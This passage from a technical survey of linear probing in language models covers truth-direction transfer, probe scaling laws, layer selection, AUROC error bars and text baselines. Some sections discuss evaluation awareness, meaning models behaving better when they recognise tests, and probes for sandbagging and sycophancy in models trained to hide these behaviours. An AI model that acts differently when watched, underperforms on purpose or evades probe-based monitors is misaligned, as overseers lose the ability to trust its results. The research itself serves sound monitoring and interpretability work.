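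Poulis and colleagues explain this with two directions. One separates true from false statements regardless of negation. The other also separates them, but the true and false sides swap when the statement contains "not". In the early layers, the second direction explains more of the difference between true and false statements. At layer 12 each explains about a third of it, and by layer 16 the first explains more.

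*Probing the Geometry of Truth* probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 and its instruct version at layer 13, both in the middle of this transition. A later layer might have given these models more than four successes out of six. The study chose layers by the distance between true and false statements relative to the spread within each group. For Llama-2-7B, this measure had a clear peak only for Spanish vocabulary, so the chosen layer may have suited that model badly too. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar change with depth in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for city statements and their negations started out opposite, became perpendicular and finally aligned. Two models could therefore differ in transfer because one reaches this alignment before the probed layer and the other after it.

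Harder tasks reduce transfer further. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57, close to chance, while a probe trained on lists of five had 0.82. Scores for probes trained and tested on lists of the same length dropped as soon as the lists had three cities. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the country without having to count. In arithmetic, probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

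Poulis and colleagues take the 0.82 as evidence that the model could do the counting task and that only the direction failed to transfer. But they did not test whether the model answers such questions correctly, and they acknowledge that a probe may learn features specific to its task. They found the same difficulty limit in all four models they studied, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether probes on a 70B model would transfer to longer lists.

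Instructions also change the direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple factual statements, the new truth directions were almost at right angles to those for the bare statements. Transfer between tasks also changed, but differently across model families. In the Llama models, the instructions mainly helped probes trained on arithmetic to classify simple facts. In Google's Gemma models, they had a stronger effect on probes trained on counting. Adding the instructions could therefore help one family more than the other, depending on which pair of tasks a researcher chose. Added context may have similar effects. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, found that it rotates and stretches truth directions, and does so differently in larger and smaller models.

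### One direction or many

Some researchers doubt that there is a general truth direction. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested three models of up to 8 billion parameters on seven question-answering datasets. Their probes predicted whether the model's own answer was correct, not whether a statement supplied by the researcher was true. Probes transferred between some similar datasets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between these and biology or mathematics datasets. The cosine similarity between most pairs of directions was below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Even probes trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh.

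*How well do truth probes generalise?* reports more favourable results, but for a single model, Llama-2-13B-chat. It covers about 1,500 probes, trained and tested on 18 datasets. Of the probes at middle and late layers, 36 per cent kept more than 80 per cent of the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on the test dataset. The probe that generalised best kept 92.8 per cent on average.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile such results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe trained on one topic can pick up a mixture of them. If so, a probe that transfers poorly would have missed a general direction that does exist. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, their probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds, but failed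 almost completely on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each one, which Ying and colleagues take as confirmation that a general direction exists.

Azizian and colleagues also trained a probe on all their datasets together, and it came close to the probes trained on each dataset separately. They still conclude that the model doesn't represent truth in one way, because adding the seven separate directions worked about as well. Suppose the first entry of the hidden state encodes truth for geography statements, the second encodes it for arithmetic statements, and the other entry is always zero. A probe that adds the two entries classifies both topics perfectly, although the two topics share no truth feature. A successful joint probe therefore shows that one weighted sum can separate true statements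 from false ones across the datasets, but not that the model represents truth in one way.

The low cosine similarities are not decisive either. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity predicted transfer only moderately well (R² = 0.56), because most directions in a hidden state hardly vary and add noise to the comparison. They weighted each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

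similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This measure predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), but it is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. Two probes that score the statements alike will classify them alike, so the result does little to explain why some directions transfer.

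These findings mostly weaken the claim that there is one universal truth direction. Azizian and colleagues don't rank models, and they found similar patterns in all three models. Poulis and colleagues found the difficulty limit in every model they tested, so neither result reverses Marks and Tegmark's order. Layer and instructions are a bigger problem for a ranking, because they can change one model's score more than another's.

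Ying and colleagues' comparison of base and chat models shows that the ranking can depend on the test. They trained probes on other kinds of truth and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both the 8B and the 70B Llama model, but 0.59 and 0.62 for the chat versions. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, the instruct version of Llama-3.1-70B did slightly better on negation than the base version. Further training thus seems to move sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods. If it affects the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements at all, it seems to bring them together. Capability also helps in some tests of lying, but *Did you lie?* reports that detectors based on hidden states do much worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie.

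The large gap between LLaMA-2-7B and the 70B models is probably reliable, because two studies found it with different tests. There is much less reason to trust the ranking of models that score closer together, such as Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### What a truth score mixes together

Even with a well-chosen layer and prompt, a truth score depends on three separate things: whether the model has the fact, whether it encodes truth in a form that the probe can read, and whether the dataset's labels match what the model treats as true. Suppose the model judges a statement correctly with probability q, the probe reads that judgement correctly with probability r, and the label matches the property the model is tracking with probability m. If the errors are independent, two of them cancel out, and the expected accuracy is

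accuracy = ½ + ½ (2q − 1)(2r − 1)(2m − 1)

A probe accuracy of 0.80 could come from a model that is right about 80 per cent of the statements, with a perfect probe and perfect labels. It could also come from a model that is right about all of them, with perfect labels and a probe that reads 80 per cent of the model's judgements correctly. If the model, the probe and the labels are each right 93 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the accuracy is 0.82. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but even if they were, the accuracy alone can't be used to work out how much error comes from each source.

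Marks and Tegmark tried to keep factual knowledge equal across models by choosing simple statements that they expected all the models to understand. Missing facts are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap between the 13B and 70B models, but the 7B model may still have been weaker on, for example, Spanish vocabulary. To check whether the probe's direction fails to transfer between topics, a researcher can also train a probe on the test topic. If that probe scores well and the transferred one does not, the model's activations contain the information, but the transferred direction does not capture it.

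Labels can also distort probe scores in less obvious ways. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* changed statements like "Thomas Edison lived in the U.S." to begin with "The inventor", because a model that associates the name with someone else could otherwise score lower for a reasonable judgement. In one of Ying and colleagues' datasets, the model is prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements count as lies because they break the user's expectation. Probes trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. A score that far below 0.5 suggests that the probes detected something related to truth but learned it with the opposite sign.

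### Do truth probes measure belief?

Levinstein and Herrmann object to inferring that one model has clearer beliefs than another about what is true because a probe on it transfers better. They accept that language models might have beliefs. They reject the argument that a system trained only to predict text can't have any, since keeping track of what is true may help it predict. They point out that humans form true beliefs even though evolution selected them for reproduction.

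Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) have a conceptual objection besides the failure on negation. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, they point out that researchers can label only well-settled facts, and that many other properties coincide with truth on such facts. For example, "true and easy to verify online" and "true and believed by most Westerners" would have the same labels as "true". A probe could learn one of these properties instead of truth and still have perfect accuracy.

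*Probing the Geometry of Truth* answers the objection about negation for at least some models, since its probes succeeded on all six topics in the most capable model. But it did not repeat Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment on the original LLaMA, in which they probed only the last layer and two others near the end. The conceptual objection is harder to answer because negation separates truth from likely text but not from common belief. For example, "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is both true and widely believed. Marks and Tegmark say that their datasets can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* makes a similar concession. Testing true statements that most people reject could help, but only if the model itself has the right answer.

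Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The representation is mostly right about facts that the model should have.
- **Coherence.** It gives consistent results for negations, combinations and rephrasings of a statement.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading it works across topics.
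- **Use.** The model relies on it when producing its output.

Transfer to negated statements tests coherence, and transfer to other topics tests uniformity. A higher transfer score for A is some evidence that it meets these two standards better than B, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because a probe trained on one dataset may have missed a more coherent direction in B, as in the example with numbers. Transfer scores don't test use, and a direction can do well on uniformity but badly on use. When Ying and colleagues shifted hidden states along the direction that worked across all their domains, the model's answers became slightly worse, while shifts along specialised directions raised its confidence in correct answers.

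## Probe scores across model sizes and families

Marks and Tegmark claimed that truth probes transfer better in larger models, based on three sizes of LLaMA-2. Wu and Wei compared 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on six tasks. The tasks included telling true statements from false ones, detecting harmful requests, and detecting replies that agree with a user's false claim. For each model and task, Wu and Wei trained probes on ten different numbers of labeled examples, from 32 to a million, and scored them all on the same 36,000 test examples.

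Their measure is probe error, or 1 minus AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 0. On the truth task, with a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.056 for Qwen2.5-72B. These figures come from a probe called CC++, which has 100,352 weights on the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 3,584 for the last-token probe described earlier. At every token, CC++ computes a weighted sum of the hidden states from all the layers. It then smooths these sums along the text and takes the highest as the example's score.

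### Two scaling laws

The first law gives the error that a probe approaches when it has plenty of labels:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the error at 1 billion parameters, and α determines how fast the error falls as models grow. For Qwen2.5 on the truth task, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22, so doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. Halving the error requires a model more than 20 times as large.

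The second law adds the number of labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

The error is 0.5 with no labels and falls towards E(N) as the number of labels grows. The fraction at the end of the formula is the share of that drop still remaining. It equals one half when D√N = B, so a probe needs B/√N labels to get halfway. For Qwen2.5 on the truth task, B is 3,400, so the halfway point is about 4,900 labels for the 0.5B model and 400 for the 72B model.

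Wu and Wei chose the square root after fitting a separate halfway point for each Qwen2.5 model. These points fell as model size increased, with an exponent of −0.51 (standard error 0.15). In the other four families, the best-fitting exponents for the same probe and task ranged from −0.11 to −0.64, so the square root is a compromise.

The last-token probe's error falls more gradually as the number of labels grows. Its law replaces the fraction with B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g), where g is another constant. On Qwen2.5, g is 0.61 and B is about 300. Setting g to 1 gives the law for CC++.

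The label law makes it possible to calculate how the gap between two models depends on the budget. The following AUROCs for CC++ on the truth task are calculations from the fitted constants, not measurements:

| Labels | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.12 |

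The law predicts a gap of 0.26 between these two models with 1,000 labels and 0.12 with a million, which matches the measured gap at a million. More than half of the 0.26 gap comes from how quickly each probe learns, and that part would disappear with enough labels. The prediction for 1,000 labels is less certain, because the law is typically off by 0.03 and in the worst case by 0.115. With the halfway points that Wu and Wei fitted to each model separately (8,200 labels and 240), the gap at 1,000 labels would be 0.32.

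### When the label budget changes the ranking

With CC++ on the truth task, Qwen2.5-14B ranks above the 32B model with 4,000 labels but below it with 10,000. This departs from the label law, under which the larger of two models in a family should score higher with any number of labels. The 14B model reached an error of 0.15 with about 3,700 labels, while the 32B model needed 4,700 to reach even 0.20. But the 32B model reached 0.10 with 9,900 labels, and the 14B model needed 17,000.

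Which probe does better also depends on the number of labels. With few labels, the last-token probe had the higher AUROC on every Qwen2.5 model, by as much as 0.28 with 32 labels on the 72B model. CC++ first overtook it at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. Before probing Qwen2.5-32B, Wu and Wei used results from the smaller models to predict that the two probes would perform equally well on it at 9,300 labels. The measured curves crossed at 9,100.

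The choice of probe changes the gap between models even with a million labels. With that many, CC++ scores 0.08 higher than the last-token probe on the 0.5B model, but less than 0.005 higher on the 72B model. The gap between the two models is therefore about 0.12 with CC++ and about 0.20 with the last-token probe.

### Size, family, facts and width

The first law fits every family, but with different constants. Doubling a model's size reduces the error on the truth task by 24% in Qwen3.5 but by only 7% in Ministral-3. At 8 billion parameters and a million labels, the fitted lines give an error of 0.057 for Qwen3.5 and 0.106 for OLMo-3. This nearly twofold difference is about as large as the one a twentyfold increase in size produces within Qwen2.5. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to which of two models from different families will score higher.

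Larger models may score higher on the truth task simply because they know more facts. Many of the statements concern obscure people and places, since Wu and Wei sampled their subjects across all levels of fame. Their sycophancy task partly controls for this by using only facts for which Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the smallest model in its family, accepted the true statement and rejected the false one. The error still fell with size, and faster than on the truth task (each doubling in size multiplied it by 0.75, compared with 0.86).

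This would suggest that missing facts are not the whole explanation, but the filter is weak. About 12 per cent of the pairs passed it, and a model answering yes or no at random would pass 25 per cent of the time, so many of the facts that passed may have done so by luck.

Width can also affect probe scores, and in Qwen2.5 it grows with model size, from 896 entries to 8,192. Wu and Wei's appendices contain no experiment that varies size at a fixed width, and they ran no control tasks. They compared pairs of models with equal numbers of layers, and the larger model had the lower error in all 18 cases. But the larger model in these pairs may also be wider, as in the comparison of Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

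Replacing the number of parameters with the width in the label law gave almost as good a fit, with a typical error of 0.024 instead of 0.023. Width predicted the error of a left-out model on the truth task with CC++ better than the number of parameters did. The number of parameters and the width rise together in these families, so such fits can hardly separate their effects.

Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B have the same width, 5,120. The last-token probe gets halfway to its final error with 65 labels on the 14B model and 63 on the 32B model, although the label law predicts that the larger model should need a third fewer. This is consistent with width, rather than size, determining how many labels a probe needs, but it is only one pair of models. CC++, by contrast, needed fewer labels on the 32B model for every target error that both models reached on the five tasks other than truth. That comparison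 is not entirely fair, because the 32B model has more layers and CC++ therefore has a third more weights on it.

### A dispute over evaluation awareness

Wu and Wei's first law held in every family they tested. Two studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether probe scores for evaluation awareness rise with model size. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use (deployment). It matters because a model that recognises tests could behave better in them than in deployment.

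*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su et al., 2025) reported that, across 15 models, a probe's ability to separate test prompts from deployment prompts increased with model size according to a power law. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no such law across 11 models. As model size increased, the probe score rose, fell and partly recovered in Qwen 2.5, and fell steadily in Gemma 2.

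Both studies follow a method that Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues used in 2025 on a single 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Mass-mean probing on 203 artificial examples, each contrasting a test with deployment, gives a direction at each layer. The researcher then scores 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models can tell about their own circumstances, by how far each prompt's hidden states lie along that direction, averaged over the tokens. The score therefore measures transfer, like the scores for truth probes, and can be low just because the direction from the artificial examples doesn't transfer well to the benchmark.

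The two studies nevertheless differ in several ways.

Chaudhary and colleagues base their power law on four model families, Gemma-3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1, none of which Manek tested. They count 15 models but name only ten: five from Gemma-3, two each from Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one from GPT-OSS. They draw a smoothed trend line but report no exponent. Only Gemma-3 has enough sizes to show a trend within a family, so the law mostly describes differences between families. Manek tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. Both could be right about the models they tested, but then the law would not be universal.

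**Qwen.** The studies agree more closely on Qwen, the only family both probed. Chaudhary and colleagues also found that scores in Qwen 2.5 did not rise with size, but they put these results in an appendix and left them out of the fit. They argued that the pattern was anomalous and that Qwen models had reportedly seen benchmark data in training. Excluding a family partly because it doesn't follow the law makes the law look more general than it is.

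The evidence for contamination also came from mathematics benchmarks. Manek tested for contamination on the benchmark that both studies used. He gave each model the first 60 per cent of each of 50 questions and compared its continuations with the real endings. The overlap was low for all 11 models (0.11 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1), with no clear difference between Qwen and the others. Qwen therefore probably had not memorised the questions, though it may have seen similar material.

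Chaudhary and colleagues measure how far the AUROC is from 0.5, so 0.2 counts as much as 0.8. Manek uses the highest AUROC of any layer. A layer that separated the prompts well but in the opposite direction, with an AUROC of 0.2, would count as a strong signal under the first measure but be missed by the second. Such reversals are plausible here because the direction comes from the hidden state at a single answer token, while the score averages over all the tokens in a prompt. Manek's 0.586 for Gemma 2 27B could therefore be an underestimate.

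**Prompt template.** Chaudhary and colleagues used instruction-tuned models with their developers' chat templates. When they tried three templates on GPT-OSS-20B, the default gave much higher scores than the other two. Manek does not state which template, if any, the probed prompts used.

Wu and Wei used the same chat format for statements given to base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. With 100,000 labels, the probe error on the tuned models was 0.60 to 0.87 times that on the base models. Instruction tuning may have made truth easier for probes to detect, or the chat format may have suited the base models less well.

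### Sampling error

Neither study reports error bars for its AUROCs, but the number of test prompts is enough to estimate them. For an AUROC of a with n examples in each class, a standard approximation by Hanley and McNeil is

SE² = [a(1 − a) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − a²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − a²)] / n²

where Q₁ = a/(2 − a) and Q₂ = 2a²/(1 + a). Q₁ is the chance that two random positive examples both score higher than a random negative one, and Q₂ is the chance that one positive example scores higher than two negative ones. With 200 examples per class and an AUROC of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.024.

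Both scores in a comparison have sampling error, so the standard error of their difference is around 0.034, compared with 0.024 for a single score. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error, or about 0.068, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. All but two of Manek's differences between neighbouring sizes are larger than 0.024, but that threshold is too low to make chance unlikely.

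| Models | Change in AUROC | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | +0.080 | 0.034 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B to 3B | +0.001 | 0.032 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B to 7B | −0.102 | 0.035 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B to 14B | +0.064 | 0.036 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B to 32B | −0.024 | 0.035 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 2, 2B to 9B | −0.096 | 0.036 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2, 9B to 27B | −0.074 | 0.039 | 1.9 |
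| Llama 3.2, 1B to 3B | −0.179 | 0.032 | 5.6 |

The standard errors and ratios are calculated from the published AUROCs as if the two scores in each comparison were independent, but all the models received the same prompts. If the same prompts are hard for both models, the true standard errors are smaller, and the two ratios just under 2 might pass the threshold.

The drop from Qwen 3B to 7B and the total drop of 0.170 (4.6 standard errors) from Gemma 2B to 27B are both hard to explain by chance. They are evidence against a steady rise with model size in either family on this measure. The partial recovery in the larger Qwen models is less certain, and there is no good evidence that 14B and 32B differ.

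With 36,000 test examples, the same formula gives Wu and Wei a standard error of less than 0.003. But their truth statements cover only 37 relations, such as "was born in", and testing on different relations could change the scores by more than 0.003.

### Choosing the layer

Sampling error also affects which layer looks best. Chaudhary et al. and Manek both used the same 400 prompts to choose the best layer and to report its score. A layer can come first partly by luck, so choosing this way inflates the reported score, especially in models with more layers. If every layer were at chance and their errors were independent, the best of 24 layers would have an expected AUROC of about 0.556, and the best of 64 about 0.568. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real bias is probably smaller. It is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.10, but it could matter for a gap of 0.02.

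*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) avoided this bias by choosing the layer with training prompts only. The chosen layer varied with which prompts were in the training set, ranging from layer 27 to layer 45 in Qwen2.5-14B.

The best layer can also show what kind of information a probe uses. In Qwen 2.5, Manek found the highest scores near the end of the network in the 1.5B and 3B models, but near the start in the 14B and 32B models. The best layer in the 14B model was the first of 48, at a relative depth of 0.021. Manek took the hidden states just before each layer's attention step, and no information passes between tokens before the first such step. If the layer numbers are as described, each vector at that layer depended only on its own token, so the average over the prompt reflected only which tokens occurred and how often.

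The AUROC of 0.754 would then reflect a difference in wording between test prompts and deployment prompts, which any reader of the text could detect. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt. The 14B model's best score is at the first layer, which is evidence against that reading for this model. It also means that the family's scores don't all measure the same thing, since a probe at the 35th of 36 layers in the 3B model can use the results of nearly all the model's processing.

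Using the same relative depth in every model would not remove the problem. Wu and Wei used 100,000 labels to test the last-token probe at every layer of the Qwen2.5 models. The best layer was always between 64 and 80 per cent of the way through the network. Probing the last layer instead raised the error by 0.084 on the 0.5B model but by only 0.018 on the 72B model. The gap between these two models would therefore be 0.066 larger at their last layers than at their best layers.

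Averaging probe scores over layers instead of taking the best layer can reverse a ranking. This happened with two Qwen3 models in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, though the margins were small. Over five types of probe, the 8B model led the 4B model by 0.712 to 0.705 at the best layers but trailed it by 0.643 to 0.661 on the average over all tested layers. These scores are quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement with the true proficiency levels and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalises large errors more than small ones.

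The linear regression probe averaged 0.531 on the 8B model and 0.630 on the 4B model. Without it, the 8B model also leads on the average of the remaining probes, by 0.002. The two models differed by a statistically significant amount at only one of the tested layers, so neither ranking is reliable.

In the same study, testing the probes on essays from collections not used in training changed the ranking more. When the training and test essays came from the same collections, Qwen3-8B scored 0.712 and the smaller E5-Large (0.6 billion parameters) scored 0.649. On new collections, E5-Large led by 0.481 to 0.453. The probes had apparently learned features of particular collections, such as their topics and languages.

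### When accuracy stops changing

An easy task can hide differences between models because all of them score close to the maximum. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports this problem in the early training of OLMo-2 1B. The probes had to tell morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". Their average accuracy over the 16 layers rose from 0.59 before training to 0.94 after 4,000 steps. After 36,000 steps it was 0.95, so accuracy showed almost no change over the last 32,000 steps.

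Probe accuracy did not distinguish the checkpoints, so Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the hidden states and measured how much it took to bring a trained probe's accuracy below 0.6. A representation is called fragile if little noise is enough. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the average amount needed fell from 18.3 to 4.7, so the checkpoints seemed to differ in fragility by a factor of almost four.

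Most of this difference came from the size of the hidden states. If all the hidden states become twice as long, it takes twice as much noise to disturb them equally, even though the classes are no easier to separate. When Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the typical size of the entries at each layer and checkpoint, the average hardly changed, going from 13.8 to 15.0. The same correction removed most of an apparent difference between early and late layers. So the noise measure separated the checkpoints mainly by the size of their hidden states, which has little to do with how well they encode morality. Hidden states can also differ in size between model families, so comparing fragility across families would need the same correction.

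One result held up when the noise was scaled. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the same early checkpoint on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on non-moral prose by Darwin. The three versions had probe accuracies of 0.74 or 0.75, but the one trained on repeated statements was the most fragile. It withstood scaled noise up to 1.37 on average, compared with 1.75 for the fables and 1.87 for Darwin. The difference from the fables was only just statistically significant, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.01 to 0.91. This is modest evidence that accuracy can miss a difference between models.

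A harder task can reveal differences between checkpoints without a new measure. On their truth task, with a million labels, Wu and Wei found that the last-token probe's error on OLMo-3 7B fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.151 at the end of the first training stage, about 1.4 million steps in. By the end of the second stage, it was 0.105. OLMo-3 32B had an error of 0.103 at the end of its first stage, so the 7B model almost matched it with one more stage of training. A model's stage of training can thus matter as much as its size.

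Many public datasets are too easy for comparing models by probe score. Wu and Wei report the AUROC of CC++ on Qwen2.5-7B with only 32 labels for 14 public safety datasets, and it was at least 0.90 on 7 of them.

### One probe for several models

All these comparisons use a separately trained probe for each model, so a difference in scores may come from how the probes were trained. Using the same probe for both models would remove that possibility, but this can work only if the entries of their hidden states correspond, which is plausible when one model was trained starting from the other.

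Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models, three from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama 3.1, to detect harmful requests in XSTest. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts in which harmless requests contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos then applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to two models derived from it. One was the developer's instruction-tuned version. The other was a distilled model, which the AI company DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on reasoning written by its stronger R1 model.

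The probes worked about as well on the successors. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the instruction-tuned models. But the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the instruction-tuned ones.

Tsatsos estimated how much loss such a rotation should cause when the two classes form equal, round clouds of points. If the direction rotates by an angle θ, the old probe should keep cos θ of the separation available in the new model. This predicts 82 to 86 per cent for the distilled models, but the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent. This is probably because part of the rotation was into directions at right angles to the probe's weights, which can't affect its score. The angle between two models' directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe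 will transfer.

Keeping the probe fixed can change which model ranks higher. The table gives the AUROCs on XSTest for three of the eight pairs of a base model and its successor:

| Pair | Probe on base model | Same probe on successor | New probe on successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled version | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
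| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its instruction-tuned version | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |

In three pairs, the successor scores slightly lower than the base model with the old probe and higher with a new one. In the other five, it scores higher with both probes. The drops with the old probe are well within their margins of error, so they don't show that the successors are worse. The two methods also measure different things. The old probe measures how well the base model's direction still separates the prompts, while a new probe can use any direction in the successor. A successor that encodes harmfulness more clearly, but along a somewhat different direction, could therefore score lower than the base model with the old probe and higher with a new one.

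Probe scores can also shift while AUROC stays nearly the same. Tsatsos applied the XSTest probes to another collection of prompts, which included harmless requests that sound harmful. At the default cut-off, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of these requests on the base models and 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled ones. On the same collection, the AUROC for separating these requests from toxic ones changed by at most 0.042 between the base and distilled models. A successor model could therefore look much worse on accuracy at a fixed cut-off, even though the probe ranks its prompts almost as well as before.

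## How much of the score the input text already explains

The best probe for evaluation awareness on Qwen2.5-14B may have detected only which words the prompts contained, which a word-counting program could also do. Every network carries forward some information about the wording, format and length of its input. A probe uses whatever separates the labels, so it can score well using these features alone, even if the model has computed nothing about the property being probed.

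Researchers can estimate how much of a probe's score the input text explains by training a text baseline, a classifier that uses the text alone, without a language model. Its features are usually counts of words and n-grams, which are short strings of words or letters. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), such a classifier had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on datasets of toxic text and of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. A probe that scores 0.95 on these datasets may therefore be detecting only words typical of toxic text or jailbreaks.

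### When the label and the format coincide

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B for the kind of reasoning a question calls for. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy. But each kind of reasoning was represented by only one benchmark, so a probe for the benchmark had the same labels and also scored 100 per cent.

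Sahoo and colleagues then used a regression to predict each hidden state from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe was about 33.5 per cent accurate, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. They concluded that the separation came entirely from format.

That conclusion is too strong, because the accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the first probe had detected a genuine direction for deduction. Subtracting what the benchmark predicts removes each benchmark's average hidden state, so the three groups end up with almost the same average. When groups have equal sizes and equal averages, logistic regression fits best with all its weights at zero, so its accuracy is at chance. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their control may remove genuine signal.

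They also left out αNLI, whose questions have two options instead of four, and the probe still separated the other two benchmarks almost perfectly. The number of options therefore can't be the whole explanation, though vocabulary and subject matter could be. So a perfect score on these data can't show whether a model represents kinds of reasoning or represents benchmarks.

A better design varies the format independently of the label. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) used a two-by-two dataset and rewritten prompts to control partly for format. Probes trained in the standard way mostly tracked the benchmark format and failed when that format was applied to other prompts. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), training on pairs in which format and context vary independently recovers a signal of the context itself. The first paper cites an earlier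 method as an example of the format problem, and both sides of the dispute over whether evaluation awareness grows with model size used that method. Their scores may partly reflect how easily a probe can read the benchmark format in each model.

The text can also reveal a model's behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). When the researchers filtered out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. They also trained models to behave in these ways without mentioning it. On these models, the probes scored 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. The extra training may have changed the hidden states in other ways, so the filtering is the cleaner test.

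The input text can affect rankings because each model writes part of the text its own probe is tested on. If model A mentions in its reasoning that it is underperforming on purpose and model B doesn't, the probe for A may score higher even if both models sandbag equally often.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's, the obvious correction, can hide information that a representation adds to the baseline. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) show this in *Conditional probing* with a hypothetical representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it, as with "run". Few words are ambiguous, so a probe would score lower on this representation than on a baseline that identifies only the word. The difference would be negative, even though the representation encodes exactly the information the baseline lacks.

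Hewitt and colleagues instead train one probe on the baseline B and another on B joined to the hidden state H:

conditional gain = score(B and H together) − score(B alone)

If the score is the negative of the log loss, the gain estimates the usable information that H adds to B.

Conditional probing can distinguish two models with the same ordinary probe score. Suppose the wording reveals whether a statement is true in 60 per cent of cases and gives no clue in the rest. A text baseline that guesses on the rest scores 60 + 40/2 = 80 per cent. Model A's hidden states encode only these clues. Model B's encode none of them but do encode the truth of a random 60 per cent of the statements. A probe on either model alone also scores 80. Adding A's hidden states to the text features leaves the score at 80, but adding B's raises it to 92, because the probe then has to guess on only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per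 cent of the statements.

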